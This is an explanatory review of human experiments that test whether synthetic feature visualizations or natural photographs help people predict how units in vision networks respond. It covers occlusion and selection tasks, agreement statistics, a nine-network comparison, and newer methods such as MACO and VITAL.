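The fourth rule, keeping the most prominent object visible, also scores 63±1%. Three of the researchers applied it by hand, judging in every trial which patch covered more of the main object. In 58 of the 180 trials they couldn't settle on an answer, often because the photograph had no single main object, and the analysis used random choices for these trials.

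The object rule does better still with the majority vote of the three researchers instead of the average of their separate scores. According to the appendix, it then reaches 70±2%, which is higher than the average online participant scored with any kind of reference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because voting cancels out some individual mistakes and the participants worked alone. Still, three people who knew nothing about the unit could together match participants who had an explanation of it, just by judging what the picture was mainly about.

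The rules work because whatever activates a unit is likely to be part of something prominent in the photograph. This is because InceptionV1 learned to name objects, and the researchers chose query photographs that are among those that activate each unit most strongly. They remark that the success of the saliency rule can be seen as confirmation that the network learned to respond to the important parts of images.

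People without reference images were wrong on 40% of trials. Synthetic reference images lowered the error rate to about 33%, which left more than four-fifths of the errors.

### Same score, different answers

Two groups can have the same average and still get different trials right. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared participants' answers trial by trial, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

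$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When both options are equally common, $p_e$ is one half, and a kappa of 0.33 means two people agree on about two-thirds of trials.

Kappa was 0.33±0.05 among participants with natural references and 0.14±0.04 among those with synthetic references, which was lower than the 0.28±0.06 among those with no references. The study's explanation is that people know how to look at photographs and so take similar information from them.

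The synthetic condition is unusual in that people agreed with each other about as often as their accuracy alone would produce. If two people each have a 67% chance of being right on every trial, independently of one another, they will both be right on 45% of trials and both wrong on 11%. They will therefore agree on 56% of trials, which gives a kappa of about 0.12. The observed kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.14, so there is little sign that people made the same mistakes or that some trials were easy for everyone.

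The same calculation for the other two groups gives 0.12 with natural references and 0.04 with no references, far below the observed 0.33 and 0.28. These participants shared a strategy that led them to the same wrong answers as well as the same right ones. Part of that strategy was probably to keep the eye-catching region visible. Kappa between participants and the saliency rule was 0.40 with natural references, 0.32 with no references and 0.27 with synthetic ones.

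Synthetic images may draw people's attention away from the obvious part of the picture, as intended, but lead different people to focus on different parts. Some would then interpret the image correctly and others would not, leaving the average unchanged. This is speculation, and the margins of error on these figures are wide, but it suggests that people reach equal scores with synthetic and natural references in different ways.

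### Easy units, hard units and hopeless trials

Scores depended more on the unit people had to judge than on the kind of reference they saw. For most units, scores were close to chance or slightly above it and similar across the five conditions, but a few units stood out. The easiest examples in the paper come from a unit in the pooling branch of mixed5a that seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black. These colours appear in the query photograph and in all the unit's references, even when the pictures otherwise differ.

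For one unit, in the pooling branch of mixed3b, people scored clearly below 50%. Neither its references nor its query photographs have an obvious common feature. Confusion alone should give a score of about 50%, so people must have been following a misleading clue. If the unit responds to something in the background, for example, keeping the main object visible would usually be a mistake.

Scores also varied a lot between photographs for the same unit. Some of this is noise, because only five people per condition answered each trial. Part of it also has to do with how much the patches changed the activation. This relative activation difference varied widely, even though every query photograph was among those that activated its unit most strongly, and people did better where the difference was larger.

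The activation difference correlated much more strongly with people's accuracy in the pooling branch of the network than in the 3 by 3 branch. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 in the pooling branch, depending on the condition, and below 0.25 in every condition in the 3 by 3 branch. The patch size and the method of choosing photographs were the same for both branches, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

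In the pooling branch, the correlation was 0.43 even for people without references. So giving people more chance to use an explanation isn't the only reason large activation differences make trials easier. When one patch of a photograph accounts for most of a unit's response, that patch probably tends to contain something conspicuous that people can find using common sense alone.

### How large an advantage could the experiment have missed?

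The experiment did not find that synthetic images are better than photographs, but it did not show that the two are equally good either. The margins in the table show how large a difference between them is still possible.

The margins are two standard errors, so the standard errors themselves are 2 points for synthetic references and 1.5 points for natural ones. If the two groups are independent, the difference between them has a margin of

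$$2\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 5 \text{ points}$$

The difference between synthetic images and photographs is 0 points using the table's figures, or 1 point using the abstract's 68%. The data therefore fit anything from a lead of about 5 points for photographs to a lead of about 6 points for synthetic images. The difference between synthetic images and blurred photographs, the weakest alternative, is 1 to 2 points.

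This calculation is approximate because it treats the answers as independent. Participants in both conditions judged the same covered photographs, so a difficult photograph lowers both averages, and its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This makes the true margin of error smaller for these particular trials. But the study used only 18 units. If synthetic images help with some units and hinder with others, a different 18 could give a different result, so the margin should be larger for units in general. We can't tell which effect is stronger without the raw data.

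Even so, the interval rules out a lead of 10 points or more for either kind of image. In the selection task, photographs led by 10 points in the laboratory and 19 online, so their advantage shrank or vanished when the question changed. Anyone who took the claim about causes at face value might have expected synthetic images to lead by 10 points here.

Synthetic images could still have a modest advantage over photographs, and even a modest advantage would matter on this task. Photographs improved people's scores by 7 points over no references. If synthetic images were 5 points better than photographs, they would improve scores by 12 points, nearly twice as much. If they were 5 points worse, they would improve scores by 2 points, less than a third as much. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

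Synthetic images could also help for only some units. Each unit received 50 answers per condition, so the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. An increase from 60% to 75% for a single unit would therefore have been indistinguishable from noise. In the first study, synthetic images seemed to raise the score for some units and lower it for others, and the overall averages here don't rule out such differences.

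To show that two explanations are equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval for the measured difference lies within that limit. The occlusion experiment would pass with a limit of 10 points but fail with a limit of 3. Narrowing the margin of error from 5 points to 2 would take about six times as many people, or about 310 per condition, and more units.

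In the abstract on the project's web page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that feature visualizations provide no "significant" advantage over other visualizations. In the published version, they changed "significant" to "substantial." "Significant" refers to the result of a statistical test, and a small experiment can fail such a test even if the advantage is real. The published wording is about the size of the advantage, and the data support it if "substantial" means more than about six points.

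The Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is less careful in a later summary, the institute's web page *Mechanistic Interpretability*. The group refers to two large psychophysics experiments and writes that feature visualization "does not convey more information to humans". The selection task supports this claim because photographs were clearly better there, but the occlusion task alone does not, because it would have missed an advantage of a few points for synthetic images.

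The two experts, by contrast, scored 4 points higher with photographs than with synthetic images, but the margin of error was about 6 points, so the difference may be due to chance. They may also have expected photographs to do better, since they had already published a study with that result and knew which kind of image they were seeing. But the network determined the right answers, so their expectations could affect their scores only through how hard they tried. Neither group's scores suggest that synthetic images have an advantage that more careful participants would have revealed.

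### The size of the patch

Zimmermann and colleagues call their task the first way to measure causal understanding of units, but certainly not the only one. The most concrete limit they discuss is that the occluding patch always has the same size and shape, so it can't closely fit the part of the image that drives the unit.

This matters most for the kind of precision that synthetic images were supposed to offer. In a photograph of a whole dog, a patch 90 pixels wide will often cover the entire head. Someone who thinks the dog's-eye unit responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to faces will then both correctly predict that this patch lowers the unit's activation more. Their predictions differ only if one patch covers the eyes and the other covers another part of the face, which requires a close-up.

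How the researchers placed the patches makes this even rarer. They searched the whole image for the positions where a patch lowered the unit's activation most and least, and the second position will seldom be right next to the eyes. In many trials, people therefore only have to judge whether the unit depends more on the dog or on the grass, which they can do as well with a rough idea of the unit as with an exact one. The occlusion task tests whether people can tell an eye unit from a face unit only occasionally, and nobody has counted how often.

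Smaller patches would allow finer distinctions, but a small patch usually changes the activation less, and people did worse where the change was small. One could instead cut out the relevant part along its outline or replace it with something else. The researchers mention more complex interventions as future work.

A plain square patch also adds straight edges and corners to the picture, and units in the early blocks respond to simple shapes of that kind. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the covered photographs were still normal input for the network by comparing its five most likely labels before and after. The labels agreed for 97.8% of the images, and they concluded that the patches had only a marginal effect on the network's overall behaviour. This result is less reassuring about single units, because a channel in mixed3a could respond to the edge of the square without changing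 the network's labels.

The experiment was also limited to one network, 18 units from two of its four branches, and one visualization method. The researchers suggest extending all three, and they designed the experiment with this in mind. Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so anyone with a new kind of visualization can show it to 50 new people on the same 180 trials and compare the result with the existing scores, without repeating the other conditions.

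## Does the result hold for other networks and harder trials?

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in six networks besides InceptionV1, the network used in all the experiments described so far. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, after collecting more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. People did well on easy trials, but when the researchers made the trials harder by choosing less extreme query photographs, accuracy fell steeply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic.

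Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel also worked on both earlier studies. The new experiment used the selection task, so it didn't directly test whether people can predict the effect of an occlusion.

### Nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger networks and larger training sets had made single units easier to understand. They had two reasons to expect this. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. A larger network also has more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things.

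Researchers developed and tuned feature visualization mostly on InceptionV1, so a result from that network alone might not be typical of other networks.

| Network | What distinguishes it | References tested |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | the smallest, with 6.8 million weights | natural and synthetic |
| DenseNet-201 | many layers, each connected to all earlier ones in its block | natural and synthetic |
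| ResNet-50 | skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it | natural and synthetic |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples | natural and synthetic |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions | natural and synthetic |
| WideResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with more channels per layer | natural and synthetic |
| ViT-B | a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other | natural only |
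| CLIP ViT-B | a vision transformer trained to match images with captions | natural only |
| ConvNeXt-B | a modern convolutional network with 89 million weights | natural and synthetic |

The two CLIP networks were trained on 400 million captioned images from a collection called LAION. Comparing them with their counterparts trained on about a million ImageNet photographs shows the effect of the training data.

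### Choosing units and participants

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, they picked a layer, with every eligible layer equally likely, and then picked a unit within it. If they had drawn directly from all units, later layers would have dominated the sample, because convolutional networks usually have more units there.

In most of the networks, the researchers could choose units from convolutions, normalisation layers (which rescale a channel's values) and the outputs of blocks with skip connections. In InceptionV1, they used only the last layers of each block, as in the earlier studies. Differences between InceptionV1 and the other networks may therefore partly reflect the kinds of layer the units came from. This doesn't affect the comparison between photographs and synthetic images, because the researchers used both to explain the same units within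 each network.

Each participant on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one network and one kind of reference. After at least five practice trials, they completed 40 main trials, each about a different unit. Five catch trials with obvious answers were mixed in. The screen layout and feedback were the same as in the first study.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the sample size using a pilot in which the first authors and other lab members judged units from InceptionV1 and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' scores differed by 10 percentage points, and scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, to keep the standard error of each unit's score below 10 points. They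 settled on 84 units because 30 answers for each unit make 2,520 answers, which can be divided evenly among 63 participants with 40 trials each.

If the spread between units was as large in the main experiment as in the pilot, the margin of error for a network's average is

$$2\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{84}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

and the margin for the difference between two networks is about 4.6 points. The experiment could therefore miss a difference of a few points between networks, but it was unlikely to miss one of 10.

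Participants had to have completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks on the website, with an approval rate of at least 99%. The researchers still rejected 57,310 of the 133,310 answers (43%), using much the same rules as in the earlier online experiments. They excluded about a fifth of the rejected answers only because the person had taken part more than once. The reported scores therefore describe attentive people, and a typical online worker might do worse.

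### Adjusting the synthetic images to each network

The published settings for feature visualization did not work well on other networks. The first authors judged from the images that the best number of optimisation steps and the best weight for the diversity term varied with the network and the unit's position in it, and in extreme cases between two units in the same layer. Using the same settings everywhere would have favoured some networks, so the researchers wrote a procedure that sets both values for each unit.

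The procedure runs at least 2,500 steps and records the size of the gradient at each one. It smooths this record and stops when the gradient is no longer shrinking.

To set the diversity weight, the procedure first finds the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces. It then looks for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activate the unit at least as strongly:

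$$\mu_k = \max\Big\{\mu \;:\; a_k\big(x_m(\mu)\big) \ge \max_{x\in D} a_k(x)\ \text{ for every } m\Big\}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $x_m(\mu)$ is the $m$-th synthetic image computed with diversity weight $\mu$. The search starts at $\mu = 1$ and multiplies $\mu$ by 10 until the images become too weak. It then tries six values between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the remaining interval each time.

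This procedure treats all networks alike and guarantees that the synthetic images strongly activate the unit, but the images may not be as clear to people as they could be. It sets the weight on the diversity term as high as the activation allows, although Borowski and colleagues had suspected that this term made some of their images harder to read. A smaller weight might have given better scores, but the study doesn't report how people did with one.

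Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted way to compute feature visualizations for the two vision transformers, and the usual method produced incoherent images. Amin Ghiasi and colleagues had published a method that produces readable images, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this step in effect a random search for images that activate the unit. With less noise or none, the images became unreadable again. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tested the transformers with photographs only, so the comparison between feature visualizations and photographs covers seven networks, all convolutional.

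### The gap appears in every network

People scored about 80% on all nine networks with natural references. With synthetic references, they scored lower on each of the seven networks tested with them. The paper shows the individual averages only in a bar chart, so the size of each gap is known only roughly. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, uses the same data to develop an automated interpretability score and plots the synthetic averages on an axis marked from 55% to 75%.

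Under the know-or-guess model, a score of 55% means knowing 10% of the answers, 75% means knowing 50%, and 80% means knowing 60%. The study had no condition without references, so we can't tell how much the synthetic images contributed even to these scores. Participants without references scored close to chance on this task in the first laboratory study, but that may not hold for the units of every network.

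Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. Most differences between networks were not significant with either kind of reference, and people did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer than on InceptionV1. The researchers write on the study's project page that InceptionV1 is "still more interpretable" than eight state-of-the-art models. The averages may suggest this, but the tests in the paper don't establish it for each of the eight.

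With synthetic references, scores tended to be lower for networks that labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately. Scores with natural references showed no such trend. Seven networks are too few to say much about the cause, but the pattern gives no reason to expect feature visualization to work better on more accurate networks.

The units that people understood from photographs were often different from those they understood from synthetic images. The rank correlation between a unit's two scores was highest in WideResNet-50, at 0.46, followed by 0.37 in InceptionV1 and 0.11 in both the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. Each score is noisy because it is based on thirty answers, and this noise lowers the correlations. Still, the correlations are low enough that synthetic images could explain some units better than photographs do.

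People's confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right with synthetic images than with photographs. Confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones for almost all networks when people saw photographs, but for at most two of the seven networks when they saw synthetic images. Researchers who study a unit through its feature visualization may therefore have little sense of whether they have understood it, and they usually have no correct answer to check against.

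### Would a robust network give better synthetic images?

Some researchers had argued that feature visualization works better on adversarially robust networks, which are trained to label adversarial examples correctly.

Random shifts and rotations suppress the fine, meaningless patterns that optimisation tends to produce, but the network remains sensitive to them. A robust network is less sensitive to these patterns, so optimisation has to produce larger, more coherent ones to raise the activation, and people should find those easier to recognise.

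Robust training helped to some extent. People scored substantially and significantly higher with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. They also scored significantly higher with the robust network's synthetic images than with those from any other network except InceptionV1, for which researchers had originally tuned the method. Robust training thus seems to have brought ResNet-50 roughly up to InceptionV1's level.

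Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues found photographs "still far more helpful" for the robust network. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but it makes it less plausible that meaningless fine patterns are the main reason synthetic images help less. If they were, the two scores should have been close for a network that is less sensitive to those patterns. Cleaner images still show only what drives a unit to its maximum, and participants still have to relate them to ordinary photographs.

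The study included only one robust network, with one level of robustness. Other robust networks might produce better images, though they would have to close a large gap.

### Less extreme photographs

In the trials described so far, the two query images came from opposite ends of the activation ranking. For each unit, the researchers set aside the 180 most strongly activating photographs in ImageNet's training set as possible references and used the next 20 as possible queries. The training set contains nearly 1.3 million photographs, so a strongly activating query was always in the top 0.02%. They chose the weakly activating query in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

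They then repeated the experiment with queries closer to the middle of the ranking, while the references stayed at the extremes. There were three harder levels:

- **Medium:** queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, where about 13,000 photographs activate it more strongly.
- **Hard:** queries from the 95th percentile, with about 64,000 photographs above them.
- **Very hard:** queries from the 85th percentile, with about 190,000 above them.

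The researchers tested natural references at all three difficulty levels for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. They tested synthetic references at only one harder level, and only for the ordinary ResNet-50, because scores with these references were already fairly low on easy trials. The paper's chart labels this level hard, but its text says the researchers did not test synthetic images in the hard condition.

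With natural references, accuracy dropped sharply even at the medium level and fell further as the trials became harder. With synthetic references, accuracy came close to 50%. The paper again presents the scores only in a chart. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level, but an analysis of just those 63 showed the same pattern.

The move from easy to medium is a large change in rank, from about the 190th photograph to about the 13,000th. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as small, which is true in percentiles, since both queries remain within the top 1%. A photograph ranked 13,000th may show the unit's preferred feature faintly, in a corner, or mixed with many other things.

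The harder trials might be unfair if moderately activating photographs activate a unit for a different reason than the strongest ones do, because the references would then lack the information people need. To check, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. A separate group of very strong activations would have appeared as a second peak, but the curves had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The researchers concluded that the queries in the harder trials probably activate the units for the same reason as the references.

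This check has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from InceptionV1, while the harder trials used the two ResNets. A unit that responds to more than one thing can also produce a single smooth peak. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to cat faces and moderately to the fronts of cars. Its top 180 photographs might all show cats, while many photographs around the 95th percentile show cars. The activations could still form one smooth curve, and people who had seen only cats would have no reason to choose the car.

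If this happens often, it is due more to the references, which show only the top of the range, than to the participants. That would still be a serious limitation of both methods, since researchers use them to draw conclusions about what a unit does in general.

Given this drop, a score of 80% on easy trials shows that people can tell some of the photographs that activate a unit most from some that activate it least, but not that they can predict its response to most photographs. Even the medium level's strong queries activate the unit more than 99% of the training set does. The same limit applies to the 92% that participants scored with photographs in the first laboratory study, which also used extreme queries.

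Accuracy fell for almost all units as the trials became harder, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well people had done on the easy trials. Researchers who pick out the clearest units by looking at the images that activate them most can't assume that they understand these units' weaker responses.

The harder trials give no sign that synthetic images overtake photographs. On ResNet-50, people shown synthetic images did little better than guessing, so photographs could hardly have done worse. Harder trials might have favoured synthetic images, because general resemblance to the top photographs is less useful there. But this evidence comes from one ordinary network on which synthetic images already did poorly. A test on InceptionV1 or the robust ResNet-50 would have given them a better chance.

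### The released answers and later experiments

The researchers published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). For each answer, the dataset records the participant's choice, confidence and response time, and includes the query and reference images. The first version, from July 2023, contains over 120,000 answers, of which more than 69,000 passed the quality checks. The paper gives later totals of 133,310 answers and 76,000 that passed.

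Zimmermann and colleagues tested two properties that might distinguish easy units from difficult ones. They expected units to be easier when the response is concentrated in one part of the image, or when the unit responds to few images. Neither property reliably predicted how well people did with natural references. Layer position was no better a predictor in most networks, although units in later layers were easier in the two CLIP networks.

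One reason for releasing the data was to reduce the need for new experiments with people. The experiment that produced the data cost about $12,000, and testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with one kind of reference would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the data to develop an automated score that avoids this expense. They checked it in a new experiment with 236 participants, using units from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that were especially easy or difficult according to the score. That experiment used only natural references, so it doesn't replicate the comparison with synthetic images.

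Klein and Brendel used a different task in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*. Participants had to match five sets of natural images, a task designed to measure the most that people could learn from feature visualizations. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, agrees with the selection-task results, but Brendel was also an author of all three forced-choice studies. A replication by an unconnected group, with synthetic and natural references on the same units, would be a stronger check than another experiment by the same team.

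## Do newer visualization methods do better?

Newer synthetic images help people more than images made with the 2017 method, but most of the experiments showing this did not compare them with photographs. In one occlusion experiment, images from magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO) at least doubled people's odds of answering correctly compared with no explanation. A smaller experiment favoured VITAL, a method from 2025. Neither experiment compared synthetic images with photographs. A third did, and a synthetic image beat a single photograph by 2.5 percentage points in trials where the photograph was deliberately chosen to be a poor match.

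### Fixing the amount of fine detail

Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* because the 2017 method works poorly on recent networks, no matter how many random shifts and rotations it uses. To find out why, they used that method to compute ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes. On average, these images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in images from older networks such as VGG.

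The 2017 method already builds an image from waves and boosts the coarse ones, but the optimisation can still strengthen the fine ones. Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks this boost is no longer enough to limit the fine waves. MACO prevents the optimisation from strengthening any wave.

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

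1. Split a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, into waves and average the magnitude of each wave. This has to happen only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with a set of phases to form an image.
3. Add a little noise, cut out a random piece covering about a quarter of the image, enlarge it, and compute the unit's activation.
4. Change the phases slightly to raise the activation, then repeat. The researchers used 256 steps.

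In symbols, the search is

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a_k\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ rebuilds the image from them. The phases are $\varphi$, the fixed magnitudes are $r$, and $D$ is the set of photographs. The transformation $\tau$ applies the noise and cropping from step 3.

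It makes sense to leave phase free because it carries most of what people recognise. A photograph of a house still looks like a house when its magnitudes are replaced with those of a photograph of a face. Fixing the magnitudes gives every MACO image as much fine detail as an average photograph, so the optimisation can't fill it with noise. It also means that MACO needs no penalty or penalty weight, and only two kinds of transformation.

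A unit that responds to narrow stripes might respond most to an image dominated by one fine wave, which MACO can't produce because of its constraint. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on may sometimes require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

MACO can also make the unimportant parts of an image transparent. To adjust the phases, it calculates how each pixel affects the activation, and it saves these gradients at every step. Their average shows which areas the optimisation kept changing, and only those areas stay visible. This mask seems useful because waves that don't help activate the unit still have to appear somewhere in the image.

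Images that look more natural can activate a unit less. For one vision transformer, images made without masking, cropping or noise produced more than twice the activation of those made with all three (11.7 versus 5.1), but they looked less like photographs of the class.

### Predicting occlusions with MACO images

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the 2021 occlusion task. They recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Those 17 may have misread the question and chosen the copy in which the important part was hidden.

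The remaining 174 participants had been randomly assigned to see images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without the mask, or no images. Those shown images saw four per unit. Everyone first practised on six trials with feedback, then completed 57 trials without feedback, one for each of 19 units in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

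All 19 units came from the networks' output layers, where each unit gives the score for a single class, such as peacock, broccoli, computer mouse or Giant Schnauzer. This task is quite different from the one in 2021, whose units were hidden-layer channels that often matched no familiar concept. Someone who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image has almost all the information the newer task requires.

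It also makes the answer easier to guess. In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the patches as in 2021, and people without images were right 83% of the time. To make guessing harder in the main experiment, they took the patch that had often covered only background and placed it on a different object or another part of the same object.

The paper shows accuracy by condition only in a chart and reports its test results as differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). The table converts these differences into odds ratios. Its last two rows come from subtracting published log-odds differences from each other.

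| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask vs no images | 0.92 | 2.5 | p < .0001 |
| MACO with mask vs no images | 0.69 | 2.0 | p < .0001 |
| MACO without mask vs 2017 method | 0.66 | 1.9 | p < .0001 |
| MACO with mask vs 2017 method | 0.43 | 1.5 | p = .005 |
| 2017 method vs no images | 0.26 | 1.3 | not significant |
| MACO without mask vs with mask | 0.23 | 1.3 | not significant |

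If people without images were right 60% of the time, as in 2021, an odds ratio of 2.0 would raise their accuracy to 75% and one of 2.5 would raise it to 79%. The gain from MACO is therefore substantial. The mask did not help, and its estimated effect was slightly negative.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the 2017 method does not help people understand deeper networks, but a non-significant result is not enough to show that. The estimate of 0.26 is almost the same as the 0.30 increase in log-odds found for that method in 2021. It comes from a different research group, so it modestly supports the earlier finding that these images help a little.

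The results also don't show that MACO's advantage grows with network depth, although the researchers designed MACO for deep networks. They chose a statistical model in which each kind of image helps equally in all three networks. A model that let the benefit vary between networks fitted about as well, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Trials with the vision transformer were harder overall, but the covered photographs might be the reason, not the synthetic images.

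The experiment had no photograph condition, so it ranks two synthetic methods but doesn't compare them with natural exemplars. In 2021, photographs and synthetic images each raised the log-odds by 0.30, and MACO's gain is two to three times as large. But the two figures aren't comparable, because a few photographs of peacocks would also have told people what the peacock unit responds to.

### Building an image to match photographs

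*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) computes an image that affects a network's earlier layers in the same way as photographs that activate a unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation.

They start with 50 reference photographs. For an output unit, these are random pictures of the class. For a hidden unit, they cut the training photographs into small patches and take the patches that activate it most, using no photograph twice. The network then processes each one, and the program sorts the values in each channel from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists. The synthetic image has to reproduce these averages:

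$$L = \sum_{c}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(z_{c,(i)} - \bar z_{c,(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{c,(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of channel $c$ for the synthetic image, $\bar z_{c,(i)}$ is that value averaged over the references, and $P$ is the number of positions in the channel. The sum runs over the channels of several layers. The full method also adds weak penalties against noise.

Sorting the values discards their positions but keeps how many are high. If dog photographs usually contain two eyes, an image with twenty eyes will have too many high values in the channels that respond to eyes, and the optimisation will remove some of the eyes. This discourages the repeated patterns typical of older feature visualizations.

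A synthetic image made to match photographs can also copy whatever usually accompanies the cause, such as the grass around a bird whose beak activates the unit. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each value by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. The grass may strongly activate some channels, but VITAL gives them no weight if they are estimated to contribute nothing to the beak unit. How well the synthetic image separates the cause from what usually accompanies it depends on how good that estimate is.

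VITAL can also sort a polysemantic unit's reference patches into groups and compute one image per group. For one channel of ResNet50, the images show a burrito and the body of a dog.

### Clear images and correct predictions

To measure how clear the images were, Görgün and colleagues first asked 58 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a class name, and how well images for a hidden unit fitted photographs that activate it. VITAL received far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods. But VITAL optimises its images to resemble such photographs, so the second rating measures nearly the same thing as its objective. The images could score highly on it without helping people understand the unit better.

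The volunteers also described class images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description came to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. This is a stricter test because nobody had told the volunteers what to look for, but it still measures how well people can name a picture rather than predict a unit's response.

The researchers ran an occlusion experiment with 42 participants on randomly selected ResNet50 units, four output and nine hidden. The comparison included DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics but can't visualize hidden units. The percentages are based on 42 answers per method for output units and 126 for hidden units.

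| Images | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The hidden units matter most here because they resemble those in the 2021 experiment. On these units, VITAL led MACO by 8 correct answers out of 126. If the answers were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as VITAL's lead over the 2017 method about 2% of the time. Only nine units were tested, so these percentages understate the uncertainty about hidden units in general. Participants were also more confident with VITAL, averaging 2.43 out of 3 compared with 2.14 for MACO.

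The trials may have been too easy. People scored 87% with images from the 2017 method, 20 points more than in 2021. There was no condition without images, so common sense may account for much of this, as it did in the MACO pilot. When everyone scores around 90%, a better explanation also has little room to raise scores. VITAL's lead was much smaller in prediction than in clarity, but an easy test would have produced a small lead in any case.

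The older methods may have been at a disadvantage too. Görgün and colleagues ran the 2017 method with MACO's noise and crops instead of its original transformations. In a separate check with 90 hidden units, images from both older methods activated the units less than the 50 most strongly activating photographs did on average, even though high activation is the methods' only aim. Zimmermann and colleagues, in their 2023 study of nine networks, had tuned the 2017 method until its images matched the activation produced by the strongest photograph. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed VITAL's lead.

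The most important missing comparison is again with photographs. VITAL needs the image patches that most strongly activate a hidden unit in order to visualize it, so a researcher could simply show people those patches. The synthetic image is worth computing only if people learn something from it that they don't learn from the patches.

### Exaggerating what is already in a photograph

Another method starts with a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes how to alter it so that whatever activates the unit becomes more prominent, while the rest stays recognisable. The aim is to explain why a unit responds to this particular photograph. Leaving out the change to wave coordinates, the objective is

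$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\rVert\Big]$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $a$ is the activation to increase, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations in an early layer $\ell$. The second term penalizes images that the early layer processes differently from the original. With a small $\lambda$, unrelated shapes appear all over the picture, and with a large one nothing visible changes. Measuring the difference in pixels instead leaves faint patterns across the background.

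When a network labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, exaggerating the features behind that label revealed that the shop's wrinkled curtain looked like the side of a truck. But the method can also mislead, because it can add features that the network never detected. Pushing a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", for example, draws parts of a bus into it, even though the network had detected nothing like a bus there. The researchers therefore show the changes only in areas that contributed to the original response.

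The network processes accentuated photographs along paths similar to those for real photographs of the same class, which was not true of the ordinary feature visualizations that Geirhos and colleagues studied.

The experiment with people used a selection task and 50 random units from mixed4e in InceptionV1. It measured each unit's response at one position rather than its average over the whole image, and every picture was cropped to the area that affects that position. To choose the target, the picture to explain, the researchers took the 1,000 pictures with the strongest responses and picked the one that the network represented least like the top photograph. For example, if a unit responds most strongly to a wheel but also responds to a clock, the clock would be the target.

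Both query images resembled the target in the network's representation, but only one activated the unit. In the example, they might be two round objects with markings. One group saw the accentuated target as the explanation, another saw the top photograph, and a third saw no explanation. After exclusions, each group had 97 or 98 people.

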